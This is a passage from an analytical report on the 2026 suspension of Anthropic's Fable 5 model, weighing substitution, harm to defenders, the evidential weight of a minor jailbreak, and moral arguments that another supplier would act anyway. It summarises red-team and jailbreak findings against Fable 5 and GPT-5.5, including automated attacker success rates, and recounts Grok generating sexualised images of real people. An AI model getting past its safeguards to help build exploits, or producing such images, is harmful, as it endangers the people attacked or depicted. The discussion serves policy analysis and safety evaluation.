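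Substitution can also make matters worse. In August 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a prescription painkiller that many people misused, replaced it with a version designed to deter abuse. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared American states by their level of OxyContin misuse before the change and found that heroin deaths then rose most where misuse had been highest. In the working-paper version, they found less evidence that overall opioid deaths fell in those states. Evans and colleagues, in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, concluded that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new version prevented. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, argue that over a longer period the move to illegal drugs pushed the overall overdose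 rate to unprecedented levels.

Researchers disagree about how much of this the new pill caused. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the evidence as mixed and cites work that dates the switch to heroin to before 2010. People with an addiction also have a much stronger reason to find a substitute than most hackers do. Still, the case shows that people can do more harm with the next best tool than with the original, so the first term of the calculation can be negative. If 10 of the 100 invented misusers gave up and the other 90 did $12,000 of harm each with their new tool, the suspension would add $80,000 of harm.

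This could happen with AI if misusers moved from a monitored model to an unmonitored one. Anthropic monitors Fable 5's traffic and can close accounts, but the developer of an open-weight model normally cannot see how people use it. How much that difference matters depends on how well monitoring works, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that a developer can reliably tell a criminal's search for software flaws from a defender's.

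There is little direct evidence about people who misuse AI. OpenAI's threat report of October 2025 described operators who used ChatGPT for part of a job and other companies' models for the rest, so some offenders already know how to use several models. But the report covers only people OpenAI caught, and it doesn't show what they did after losing their accounts. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris claims, without giving figures, that the suspension inconvenienced Chinese developers who were copying American models but did not slow them down, because they carried on with GPT-5.5.

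### Grok and the importance of ease

In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, so that they appeared in bikinis or transparent clothing. This caused widespread harm, even though software for making such images was already common and had existed for years. Kapoor and colleagues mention Photoshop, face-swapping programs and a bot on the messaging service Telegram that produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

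Grok made it far easier, because a user could reply to someone's photograph with a short request and Grok would post the altered picture in public, where the person's friends and followers could see it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated at least 1.8 million in nine days. Even the lower estimate is many times the Telegram bot's output.

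Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, and the Philippines followed. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then announced in mid-January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

Grok added risk even though other tools could do the same thing, so xAI would have been wrong to defend it on that ground. Many of the people who typed a request under a stranger's photograph would probably have given up rather than install a separate program. Those who did switch would have done less harm on average, because a picture on someone's own computer does not automatically reach the victim's followers. Two years earlier, Kapoor and colleagues had judged the marginal risk of open-weight image models to be considerable, partly because the models made the task much easier for people without skills. The volume estimates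 cannot confirm how many people would have given up, since they count images on X and do not follow users elsewhere.

The restrictions also differed greatly in how much legitimate use they prevented. A national block took away the whole chatbot, including every harmless use. Stopping one kind of edit had very little effect on legitimate users, because few people have a good reason to undress a stranger in a photograph.

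On the public evidence, Fable 5 differed from Grok on both counts. It was no easier to misuse than its rivals and may have been harder, since it refused the researchers' first request and they then needed several manual steps. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports that the open letter's signatories also claimed GPT-5.5 and other models could find the same flaws without a bypass, but Moussouris appears to be the only signatory who had read Amazon's report. Anthropic also could not block the harmful use as cleanly as X could, because a criminal and a maintainer may both type "fix this code".

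### What defenders lost

The open letter is the fullest account of what was lost by withdrawing the model. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works at the security company Corridor, organised it and addressed it to Lutnick and Cairncross. It had just over 40 signatures on 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, and nearly 150 within days. The signatories included the chief executive of the security company Sophos and a founder of Veracode, which tests software for flaws.

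They argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Security teams use such models to look for flaws before attackers do, write rules that detect intrusions, and analyse malicious software. Stamos told Axios that the proofs of concept that had apparently alarmed the White House are useful to both attackers and defenders. Code that demonstrates a flaw can guide an attacker, but it also helps a security team understand what to protect. He added that China was already using and stockpiling vulnerabilities, which made it urgent to fix them first.

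Moussouris wrote for Luta Security that the researchers' requests worked because they were defensive, so no developer could block them without making the model worse at repairing code. The "bypass" consisted of finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix, which is a defender's daily work. According to Fortune (2026), she accepted that the technique was easy but held that the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

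Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, reports in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the company's Firefox browser team fixed 271 bugs in a single release after Mythos Preview had found them. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, who had repaired 97 of the flaws. Krikorian warns that most of these flaws are not working exploits.

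His figures show that the best models are useful to defenders, but they come from Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. It is much less clear what defenders lost when Fable 5 was suspended. The signatories themselves complained that its safeguards had become "a source of humor" on launch day, and CyberScoop reports that security workers could not get it to do basic defensive tasks. Users lost nothing on requests the classifiers would have flagged, because Opus 4.8 already answered those and stayed available during the suspension. They did lose Fable 5's help with requests the classifiers let through, including much ordinary programming and, as Amazon's researchers had discovered, some repair of insecure code. Project Glasswing's members lost more, because their version, Mythos 5, lacked these cybersecurity safeguards.

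Some harms may last longer than the eighteen days. Security leaders told Axios that developers might now remove abilities that defenders rely on, for fear that the government would punish them next. Moussouris thinks this has begun. In July she wrote that every American developer was under pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards, and she complained that the new classifier on Fable 5 was interrupting defensive work. She had seen a similar problem with the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and dual-use exports. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software" so broad that they also covered sharing information about newly found flaws, and she spent years helping to negotiate exemptions.

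Customers may also decide that they could lose access to an American model too easily. The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the ban as evidence that buyers could not rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%, though investors may have liked the model for other reasons. If customers move to open-weight models as a precaution, they will take their legitimate work and any misuse to systems that no developer can monitor or recall.

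### When the two sides do not cancel

If GPT-5.5 is good enough for attackers, it must also be of some use to defenders. That weakens the defenders' case, because it means they did not lose much either.

Go back to the invented example, in which the model enables $1 million of harm and $3 million of benefit. Suppose everyone switches, and the substitute is 90% as good for both groups. The suspension prevents $100,000 of harm and destroys $300,000 of benefit. If the substitute is only 50% as good, the figures are $500,000 and $1.5 million. The suspension does more damage than good in both cases, and the quality of the substitute changes only the size of the loss. In general, if *s* is the quality of the substitute as a fraction of the original:

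*Net effect = (1 − s) × (total harm − total benefit)*

When substitution is equally easy for everyone, the fact that other models can do the same thing shows that a suspension has little effect, but not whether that effect is good or bad. That depends on whether the model does more harm than good overall, or on whether the substitutes serve one group better than the other. In this example, the suspension becomes worthwhile if the substitute is 90% as good for legitimate users but less than 70% as good for misusers.

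Defenders may find it harder than attackers to switch to another model. SC Media quotes the complaint that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". A bank, for example, may need months to approve a new supplier, and it may refuse to send its code to Zhipu's online service because Chinese law can compel companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. For Fable 5, this difference was probably modest, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were American products that many companies could already use.

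Attackers may also find a suspended model easier to replace than legitimate users do, because they need it for a narrower range of work. An attacker may need one exploit that any of eight models can write, while a company may have chosen Fable 5 for long programming tasks that the other models do badly. This difference is the best argument against the June suspension, provided that attackers wanted only what Amazon's researchers had obtained.

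The speed of repairs also matters, because defenders and attackers are often looking for the same flaws. A better model might find 90% of the flaws in a program, and a weaker one 60%. Defenders search first and repair some share of what they find, and then attackers search the same code. The table gives the chance that a particular flaw is still open and an attacker finds it, assuming the two searches are independent.

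| Share of found flaws repaired in time | Both sides have the better model | Both sides have the weaker model | Only defenders have the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 24% | 6% |
| 67% | 36% | 36% | 24% |
| 6% | 85% | 58% | 57% |

Taking the better model away from both sides makes an attack more likely to succeed if defenders repair more than two thirds of the flaws they find, and less likely if they repair fewer. The 6% in the last row is the share of reported flaws that open-source maintainers had repaired by late May, according to Krikorian's figures. It is probably too low for the long run, since many of the reports were recent, but it suggests that the defenders' argument is much stronger for Firefox, which has its own security team, than for a free program that one volunteer maintains. A model that can write and test repairs should raise the share, which is a reason to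 value the ability that Amazon's researchers used.

Finding flaws is only part of taking over a network. An attacker must complete a long series of steps, so a small advantage at each step compounds. A model with a 98% chance of completing each step would finish all 32 steps of a simulation like AISI's about 52% of the time, while a model with a 95% chance would finish only 19% of the time. Withdrawing the better model would therefore hinder attackers more than a comparison on single tasks suggests. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both completed AISI's simulated network, though Mythos Preview did so more often, so Stamos overstated the difference when he told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. The case for restricting Mythos 5 was still stronger than the case for restricting Fable 5, as long as Fable 5's safeguards blocked this kind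 of attack even when someone used Amazon's technique.

The last column of the table roughly matches what the Commerce Department chose on 26 June, when it restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations and nobody else. That arrangement does better than the other two in every row. But where defenders repair only 6% of what they find, it lowers the attacker's chance by one percentage point compared with giving everyone the weaker model.

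## Can a minor result justify withdrawing a more capable model?

Anthropic's defence is that Amazon's researchers got little out of Fable 5. Someone could accept that and still want the model offline, for fear of what else might get past the same safeguards. *The Once and Future Fable 3*, a blog post on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, where the damage is minor but the cage has still failed.

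Spelled out, the argument for suspension has five steps:

1. The model underneath Fable 5 has dangerous abilities that other public models lack.
2. Releasing it to the public was acceptable only because of the safeguards.
3. Amazon's finding shows that the safeguards can fail.
4. Safeguards that fail on a mild request are more likely to fail on a dangerous one.
5. A short pause to check costs less than finding out from an attack.

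Even if GPT-5.5 wrote the same exploit as Fable 5, the argument would still hold, because the argument is about what Fable 5 might do next.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's version of the case on 13 June, the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). He described this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, and did not claim to have examined the finding himself.

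His statement could mean that the technique had already unlocked the dangerous abilities, or only that it had shown the barrier could fail. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that administration officials claimed the first, saying the technique unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities. If that were true, the government would hardly need the rest of the argument. But Anthropic denies it, nobody has published evidence for it, and Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, concludes from Moussouris's description that the technique did not unlock Mythos's most potent abilities.

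The more modest claim is easier to defend, and it may be the one the government legally needed. Rozenshtein, a law professor, doubts that remote use of a model counts as an export. He argues that to justify a blanket ban, the Commerce Department would have to show that Anthropic's guardrails were inadequate and that cutting off access was therefore a reasonable precaution.

### What the safeguards were holding back

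Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares Mythos 5, running without safeguards, with Opus 4.8, the model that answers when Fable 5's classifiers block a request.

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Find a flaw without clues and crash the program | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Steps completed towards a full exploit of Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
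| Write a full working exploit for Firefox from known crashes | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The two models perform similarly at reproducing known flaws but very differently at turning flaws into working attacks. Amazon's researchers mostly obtained reports of flaws, and models differ least at producing those. Their minor result is therefore little evidence of how much damage Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed completely.

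Anthropic ran these tests itself and benefits from a reputation for powerful models. But AISI also tested early versions of Mythos 5 and found that it did better than GPT-5.5 on expert-level tasks. AISI judged the model capable of attacking a small, poorly secured company network once it had initial access. On a new simulated network with basic defences, Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model, though no model finished.

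Security professionals disagree in the open letter, which according to Kahn says Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and weaponising them. The table partly supports this for finding flaws, but a tenfold difference in weaponising them on Firefox is hard to reconcile with the letter. However, the Firefox test removed some of the browser's normal defences and did not include GPT-5.5. Anthropic also places Mythos 5 in the lower of two tiers in its risk framework, for models that still need human input to complete large operations.

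The underlying model seems to have been more dangerous than its public rivals in June 2026, but that may not stay true for long. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that Anthropic expected other companies to release models of this class, with fewer protections, within six to twelve months.

### Did the safeguards fail at all?

Anthropic can hardly dispute that the release depended on the safeguards, since its launch announcement said that Mythos-class models "present significant risks". But in the system card, it said only that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and it promised quick repairs if a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of behaviour, became public. That standard allows for a single narrow failure, but not for an easy way to reach the dangerous abilities.

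Some people deny that anything failed. An Anthropic source told Axios that the finding revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Moussouris told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended" and that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). The LessWrong post also argues that nothing failed, using the metaphor of a bear that never left its cage.

Anthropic concedes slightly more in its official reply, calling the behaviour a borderline case that fell inside the safety margin. By this account, the researchers got past an outer safeguard but reached only routine defensive work, while the dangerous capabilities remained blocked.

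The reply is plausible for the flaw reports but less convincing for the exploit. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers should block. The list classes fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign, finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk, and developing exploits as high-risk, a category Anthropic intends to block. The company could answer that code demonstrating a known flaw in a test program is far from being a weapon, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Still, the demonstration was closer to the most dangerous uses than the phrase "safety margin" suggests.

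Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can find, and to withhold the ones they cannot. But a request to examine a file can look the same whether the file contains an easy flaw or one that only Mythos could detect, so a technique that gets help with the easy flaw might also get help with the hard one. Anthropic's comparison does not show whether it would, because it covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, which weaker models could also find.

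*The Once and Future Fable 3* proposes an experiment to test whether the disputed technique makes Fable 5 more useful to attackers than weaker models. Testers would take real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos had exploited and that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who did not know where the flaw was would then try to exploit it, some using Fable 5 with the disputed technique and others using the two weaker models. If the Fable 5 group did no better, the safeguards would have blocked the capability that the weaker models lack. The post predicts that result and argues that the government could easily have proved its case if it had one. Neither side has published such a test.

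### What a small failure says about larger ones

Without that experiment, officials had to guess how much a mild failure revealed about the safeguards as a whole. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, shows what that guess depends on.

Safeguards are "broadly weak" here if a determined attacker could use the model's dangerous abilities without great effort. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there was a 5% chance before Amazon's report that Fable 5's safeguards were broadly weak, and that weak safeguards would produce a finding like Amazon's 90% of the time. We still need to know how often strong safeguards would produce the same finding. The table shows 1,000 hypothetical models in Fable 5's position, 50 with weak safeguards and 950 with strong ones.

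| | Strong safeguards produce the finding 70% of the time | Strong safeguards produce it 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Weak models with such a finding | 45 | 45 |
| Strong models with such a finding | 665 | 95 |
| Chance that a model with the finding is weak | 45 / 710, or about 6% | 45 / 140, or about 32% |

In the first case, the finding raises the chance of weak safeguards only from 5% to 6%. In the second, the chance rises more than sixfold. Sacks and Anthropic could agree on what Amazon's researchers did and on how dangerous the underlying model is, but reach opposite conclusions if they disagreed about how often strong safeguards show minor failures.

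The example leaves out that the researchers apparently found nothing worse. Weak safeguards might often have let them get something much more serious. Suppose researchers would get a minor result and nothing worse 40% of the time if safeguards were weak, and 70% of the time if they were strong. The chance that Fable 5's safeguards were weak would then fall from 5% to about 3%, so Amazon's report would be mildly reassuring. This holds only if the researchers tried to get something worse, which is unclear from the public accounts.

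### How often strong safeguards fail in small ways

Most of the work in Anthropic's bug bounty went into a public competition that tested nearly identical safeguards on Opus 4.8. By 5 June, participants had made about 100,000 attempts. Two succeeded, each on just one of the simpler tasks. A smaller private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Anthropic cautions that participants could not automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might.

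Two successes in 100,000 attempts is a very low rate, but a popular model receives many attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 50,000 chance of success, about 5,300 attempts would give a 10% chance of at least one success, and about 60,000 would give a 70% chance. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. With that many potential testers, somebody was likely to get a minor result past even excellent safeguards, and officials would hear about that attempt but not about the thousands that failed.

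Repeated attempts make success much more likely still. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could make 400 moves and start again when blocked. SC Media reports that it succeeded in 5.4% of runs against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. The tasks were mostly simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server. At a 5.4% success rate, 22 runs give a 70% chance of at least one success. Amazon's finding would therefore be unremarkable if it took a week of automated attacks, but more worrying if it took ten minutes of casual typing. Neither Amazon nor the government has said how many attempts it took.

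Results from other models also suggest that minor failures are normal. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the American security think tank CNAS, describes an Anthropic defence that had survived 198,000 attempts by January without a universal jailbreak, though testers still found narrower ones. The paper explains that a classifier learns the boundary between safe and dangerous requests from examples, which can't cover every case.

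The more troubling evidence about Fable 5 came from AISI, and Anthropic published it on launch day, 9 June. Within a few hours, AISI's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer individual questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, though not reliably a complete one. AISI warned that its interim results did not measure how robust the safeguards were compared with those on other models. But multi-step malicious work is closer to what officials feared than anything known from Amazon's report. AISI's results were also better evidence of broadly weak safeguards than what Amazon supplied two days later.

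Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and that the jailbreaks reported so far were minor. AISI's result does not seem to fit that description, unless "minor" means that the answers were no better than other models would give. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed the safeguards, and that Anthropic disputed that his examples showed a real breach of its core protections. Anthropic's claim covers only what people had found by the end of June, when testers were still looking.

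The assessment by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) should carry the most weight. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Their finding on the old safeguards matters most here, because Amazon's technique still worked against them.

If CAISI would give that verdict to 90% of strong safeguards and mistakenly to 20% of weak ones, the chance that the safeguards are weak would drop from 32% to about 10%, even in the worse column of the table. However, the public knows of the verdict only through Anthropic, which did not say what standard the testers applied. Both Anthropic and the department also had reason to welcome a favourable verdict on the day the controls ended.

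### What a pause has to achieve

A suspension on these grounds is a precaution, so its value depends on how bad the outcome would be if the safeguards turned out to be weak. Suppose a pause would prevent all the harm that weak safeguards would allow during those weeks, beyond what attackers could do with other models. If there is a 5% chance that the safeguards are weak, the pause is worthwhile if that harm would be more than 20 times as large as the losses from the pause. At a 6% chance, the harm would have to be about 17 times as large, and at 32%, about 3 times.

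A finding therefore matters less than it first appears to. If the model's potential harm is 50 times the harm of a pause, the model was too dangerous to release in the first place. If it is twice the harm of a pause, even a 32% chance does not justify pausing. Amazon's report should change the decision only if the ratio lies between the old threshold of 20 and the new one, which is 16 if strong safeguards often show such failures and 3 if they rarely do.

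*The Once and Future Fable 3* surveyed the dispute and found White House officials who had criticised Anthropic for not taking the model down, but none who had criticised the release itself. Officials who held that view must have thought Amazon's finding revealed a great deal. The National Security Agency, which reportedly wanted emergency controls before the launch, could have supported a suspension without that finding.

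A pause also has to accomplish something. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. A patch makes sense if the problem is one technique, but if the safeguards are broadly weak, it leaves all the other techniques available and the public is hardly safer when the model returns. Anyone who suspended Fable 5 because the finding pointed to wider weakness should have waited for a broad test of the safeguards, such as the one CAISI reportedly carried out, before restoring access, even if a new classifier already blocked Amazon's technique.

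Instead of pausing access, Anthropic can rely on its monitoring to catch attacks that get through. That makes it less dangerous to learn about a weakness while people are using the model. Monitoring is a good substitute for a pause against slow campaigns that need the model's help throughout, but it works poorly against an attacker who needs a single answer, because closing the account does not take back a working exploit for an unrepaired flaw.

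*The Once and Future Fable 3* offers a different reason to pause. It calls the government's grounds nonsense, but argues that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and disputed the request afterwards, because a later request might be justified and urgent. This is a reason for companies to comply at first, whatever the evidence, but not a reason for the government to ask, or for a model to stay offline for weeks after the evidence turns out to be thin.

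### Would this standard stop every release?

Anthropic claims that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and warns that such a standard would therefore halt all new releases. CNAS agrees that all models are vulnerable in principle but adds that good defences can make successful attacks much harder.

The warning, if taken literally, overstates what the argument for suspension requires. That argument applies only to models whose hidden abilities exceed what the public can already get, and most new models have no such abilities. Developers could still release weaker models, even ones that are easy to jailbreak.

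Anthropic has a point about the most capable models, though. If even the best safeguards show a minor failure within days, a rule that treats each failure as grounds for suspension would take every such model offline soon after its release. The rule also wouldn't distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, because nearly all of them would fail it. A government might still decide that no model of this class should be on public sale until someone can build better safeguards, but then it should refuse the release rather than wait for a researcher to find the inevitable flaw.

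The treatment of GPT-5.5 tests whether the government is applying its standard consistently. CNAS reports that in April AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. That is a more serious kind of failure than the one Amazon is known to have found. GPT-5.5 had also completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. Yet it stayed on the market, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Officials could reply that GPT-5.5 is less dangerous than the threshold set by Mythos. AISI's tests do put it behind, but a modest lead seems a weak reason to suspend one model for a narrow failure while leaving the other on sale after a universal jailbreak.

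A workable standard would have to depend on how much effort the failure took and how far it reached. On both counts, what is publicly known of Amazon's report is less alarming than AISI's work on either model.

### Why the argument does not reach Mythos 5

The June order also covered Mythos 5, but the argument from failed safeguards does not apply to that model. The vetted organisations that had Mythos 5 could already use the abilities that Fable 5's classifiers restricted, so a way around those classifiers gave them nothing new. The limit on who could use Mythos 5 protected the public from it, and Amazon's finding had no bearing on that limit.

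*The Once and Future Fable 3* therefore argues that there was no reason to take down Mythos 5, even if the jailbreak of Fable 5 had been real. It concedes that controlling only the weaker-looking product might have seemed odd, but argues that this would have let the defenders in Project Glasswing continue their work.

A separate case for suspending Mythos 5 would need evidence that the wrong people were gaining access to it. Tom's Hardware reports one earlier failure of this kind, in April, when unauthorised outsiders reached the restricted Mythos model of the time with the help of information from a data breach. The unconfirmed suspicion about a China-linked group would also be part of that case, although the LessWrong post, citing The Verge, says it arose from confusion over a brief incident weeks earlier.

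An intrusion into a user's account is much less likely than a classifier bypass to have only a minor result. Someone who gets past a classifier may obtain one harmless answer, but an intruder with a working Mythos 5 account can use the model's full hacking ability from the first request. Even one confirmed intrusion could justify cutting off the affected accounts immediately, or suspending access for everyone if Anthropic could not identify them.

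## Is it a good reason that someone else would supply the capability anyway?

Anthropic compared Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 to show that the jailbreak had added little danger. The same comparison can also be used as a moral defence, on the grounds that someone else would have supplied the capability anyway. In the 1970s people defended British arms sales to South Africa this way, and scientists used the same argument to justify taking jobs in weapons laboratories. Philosophers of the period invented cases to test the defence, and these cases show which parts of it are sound.

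### The chemist, the bandits and the gunmen

Bernard Williams described the best-known case in *Utilitarianism* (1973), a book-length debate with J. J. C. Smart. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older chemist replies that if George refuses, the laboratory will carry on and the post will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously.

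If only results count, George should take the job, because his family gains and the research goes more slowly. Williams thinks this is the wrong answer because it ignores the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do, and treats George's deepest convictions as one more factor to add up. But Williams doesn't think other people's conduct is always irrelevant. In his second example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to spare nineteen if a visitor shoots one. Williams supposes the visitor should probably accept.

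A careful AI developer can make the older chemist's argument for going first. Anthropic expected competitors to follow within a year with fewer protections, so the public might be better off getting such a model from Anthropic. This argument depends on the competitors really being less careful, which a company that wants to release a model has a motive to believe. George is also obscure, and Williams says his choice would hardly influence anyone, whereas other developers watch what Anthropic does.

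Jonathan Glover is more sympathetic to the defence. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he judges actions by their results, so he accepts that an act with no bad effects isn't wrong, even if the world would be better without acts of that kind. But he thinks people who use the defence often overlook side effects. A scientist who takes the weapons job gives up more useful work, makes the field more respectable among his colleagues, and will look like a hypocrite if he campaigns against it. Each person's act can also make the next person's more likely, as when people sell a falling currency because others are selling. Similarly, a developer that releases a model because its rivals are about to release theirs may cause them to hurry.

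Glover also warns against treating a very small harm as no harm. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later they feel guilty about stealing whole lunches, so each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred plates instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, and the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", in the text reprinted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013). The villagers are as hungry as after the first raid. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of a noticeable harm to each of a hundred people, which adds up to one stolen lunch.

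The closest match to several suppliers offering the same capability is a case in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that his shot made no difference. If that excused them, neither would have done anything wrong, which Parfit considers absurd. He argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it harms no one by itself.

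In one kind of case, Parfit accepts the defence that the harm would have happened anyway. Someone has tricked a man into drinking a deadly poison. A second person can save a stranger's life, but only in a way that painlessly kills the poisoned man a few minutes early. Parfit says the second person acts rightly, because the man was about to die anyway and the stranger lives. If the second person had no one to save and would have killed the man even without the poison, Parfit counts the second person among those who together did the harm. The defence therefore depends partly on whether a supplier would still have supplied the capability if nobody else had.

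By that test, Anthropic is poorly placed to use the defence. It released Fable 5 while claiming that the underlying model was better at hacking than any other, so it wasn't following rivals who had already made the harm unavoidable. Five of the eight models that it says reproduced the exploit are its own. An attacker could use a substitute from any developer, but Anthropic can't excuse itself by citing its own models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

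The shooting case is unfair to Anthropic in another way, though. Parfit's gunmen only do harm, while Fable 5 also wrote and repaired a lot of software. If such models do more good than harm overall, their developers may have done nothing that needs an excuse.

### An excuse, a forecast and a reason for regulators

Someone who says that others would supply the capability anyway may be excusing someone from blame, predicting what a suspension would achieve, or giving a regulator a reason to leave the model alone.

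"Someone else would supply the capability anyway" is a weak excuse. By Parfit's reasoning, several companies that knowingly supply the same dangerous capability can't each escape blame by pointing to the others.

The forecast that someone else would supply the capability can be true, and if it is, it matters a great deal. If misusers would move to GPT-5.5, suspending Fable 5 would prevent little harm, whoever is to blame for that harm. The forecast can be probable even if no particular rival is certain to supply the capability. If each of two rivals independently has a 70% chance of continuing to supply an equal model, there is a 91% chance that at least one will.

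A regulator, unlike a company, may be able to change what other suppliers do. Anthropic can't switch off GPT-5.5, but the US government could have ordered OpenAI to restrict it. When Anthropic told officials that GPT-5.5 gave the same results, they could have replied that they would look at GPT-5.5 next. They couldn't have said the same about Kimi K2.7, whose developer is in China. Kimi K2.7 therefore supported Anthropic's case to the Commerce Department more strongly than GPT-5.5 did.

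Parfit also thinks that doing the best you can alone may not be enough. In his view, you should ask whether you belong to a group that could do better by acting together, and persuade the group to do so if you can. For an AI company, this would mean asking for rules that also bind its rivals. Anthropic has partly done this by calling for a transparent statutory process.

### How small additions accumulate

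Comparing a new model with what is already available is the right way to predict what that one model will add. But the comparison is misleading if developers and regulators only ever look back to the previous release.

Suppose each new model raises the expected harm from misuse by 3%, and a regulator intervenes only when a single release raises it by 5% or more. The regulator would never intervene, yet the expected harm would rise by 34% after ten releases (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34) and double after 24. If several companies together release one model a month, the doubling takes two years, and each company can truthfully say at the time of its release that its rivals' models are almost as dangerous. Like the bandits who each took one bean per plate, each company adds a small part of a large harm.

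Parfit makes a similar point about small risks. Nuclear engineers might decide to ignore any fault with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on a given day. But a reactor has many components and there are many reactors, so the engineers will soon have run that risk a million times, which makes the chance of at least one catastrophe 63%.

Harm may also rise in jumps. Glover distinguishes effects that build up gradually from effects with a sharp threshold, such as winning an election by one vote. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on his essay, gives pollution as an example of the gradual kind. Hacking ability has some effects of each kind. If one model completes 16 steps of a 32-step attack and the next completes 20, the second may add little danger on its own, because neither can finish. A later model that improves by the same amount may be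 the first to finish the attack and take over the whole network. A rule based only on the size of each improvement would treat these two advances alike.

The baseline did shift in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. By June it was citing GPT-5.5, a generally available model that had come close to Mythos Preview in AISI's tests, as evidence that the results from Fable 5 were nothing special. Anthropic gave better safeguards, not GPT-5.5, as its reason for releasing Fable 5. Even so, an ability that had seemed too dangerous for the public in April had become part of the baseline by June without anyone deciding that it should.

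Defenders can improve too, so a rising baseline doesn't prove that the world is becoming more dangerous. In the example, if they cut the expected harm by 3% after each release, it is about 1% lower after ten releases than at the start. Finding out whether the danger is growing requires measuring the total expected harm, which a comparison with last month's model can't do.

### GPT-2 and the people who copied it

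In 2019, OpenAI had to decide how much weight to give other people's models when it built GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text. It held back the full version, with about 1.5 billion parameters, because of the risk of misuse. It published smaller versions in stages, starting with 124 million parameters and reaching 774 million in August.

When OpenAI published its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019), it had already spoken with five organisations that had replicated GPT-2, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*. In the follow-up, OpenAI said that it planned to release the full model within a few months. It said that a research partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this plan, but it did not list a competing release as a reason to change it.

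When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it acknowledged in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that others had released larger models since August. It said it had kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

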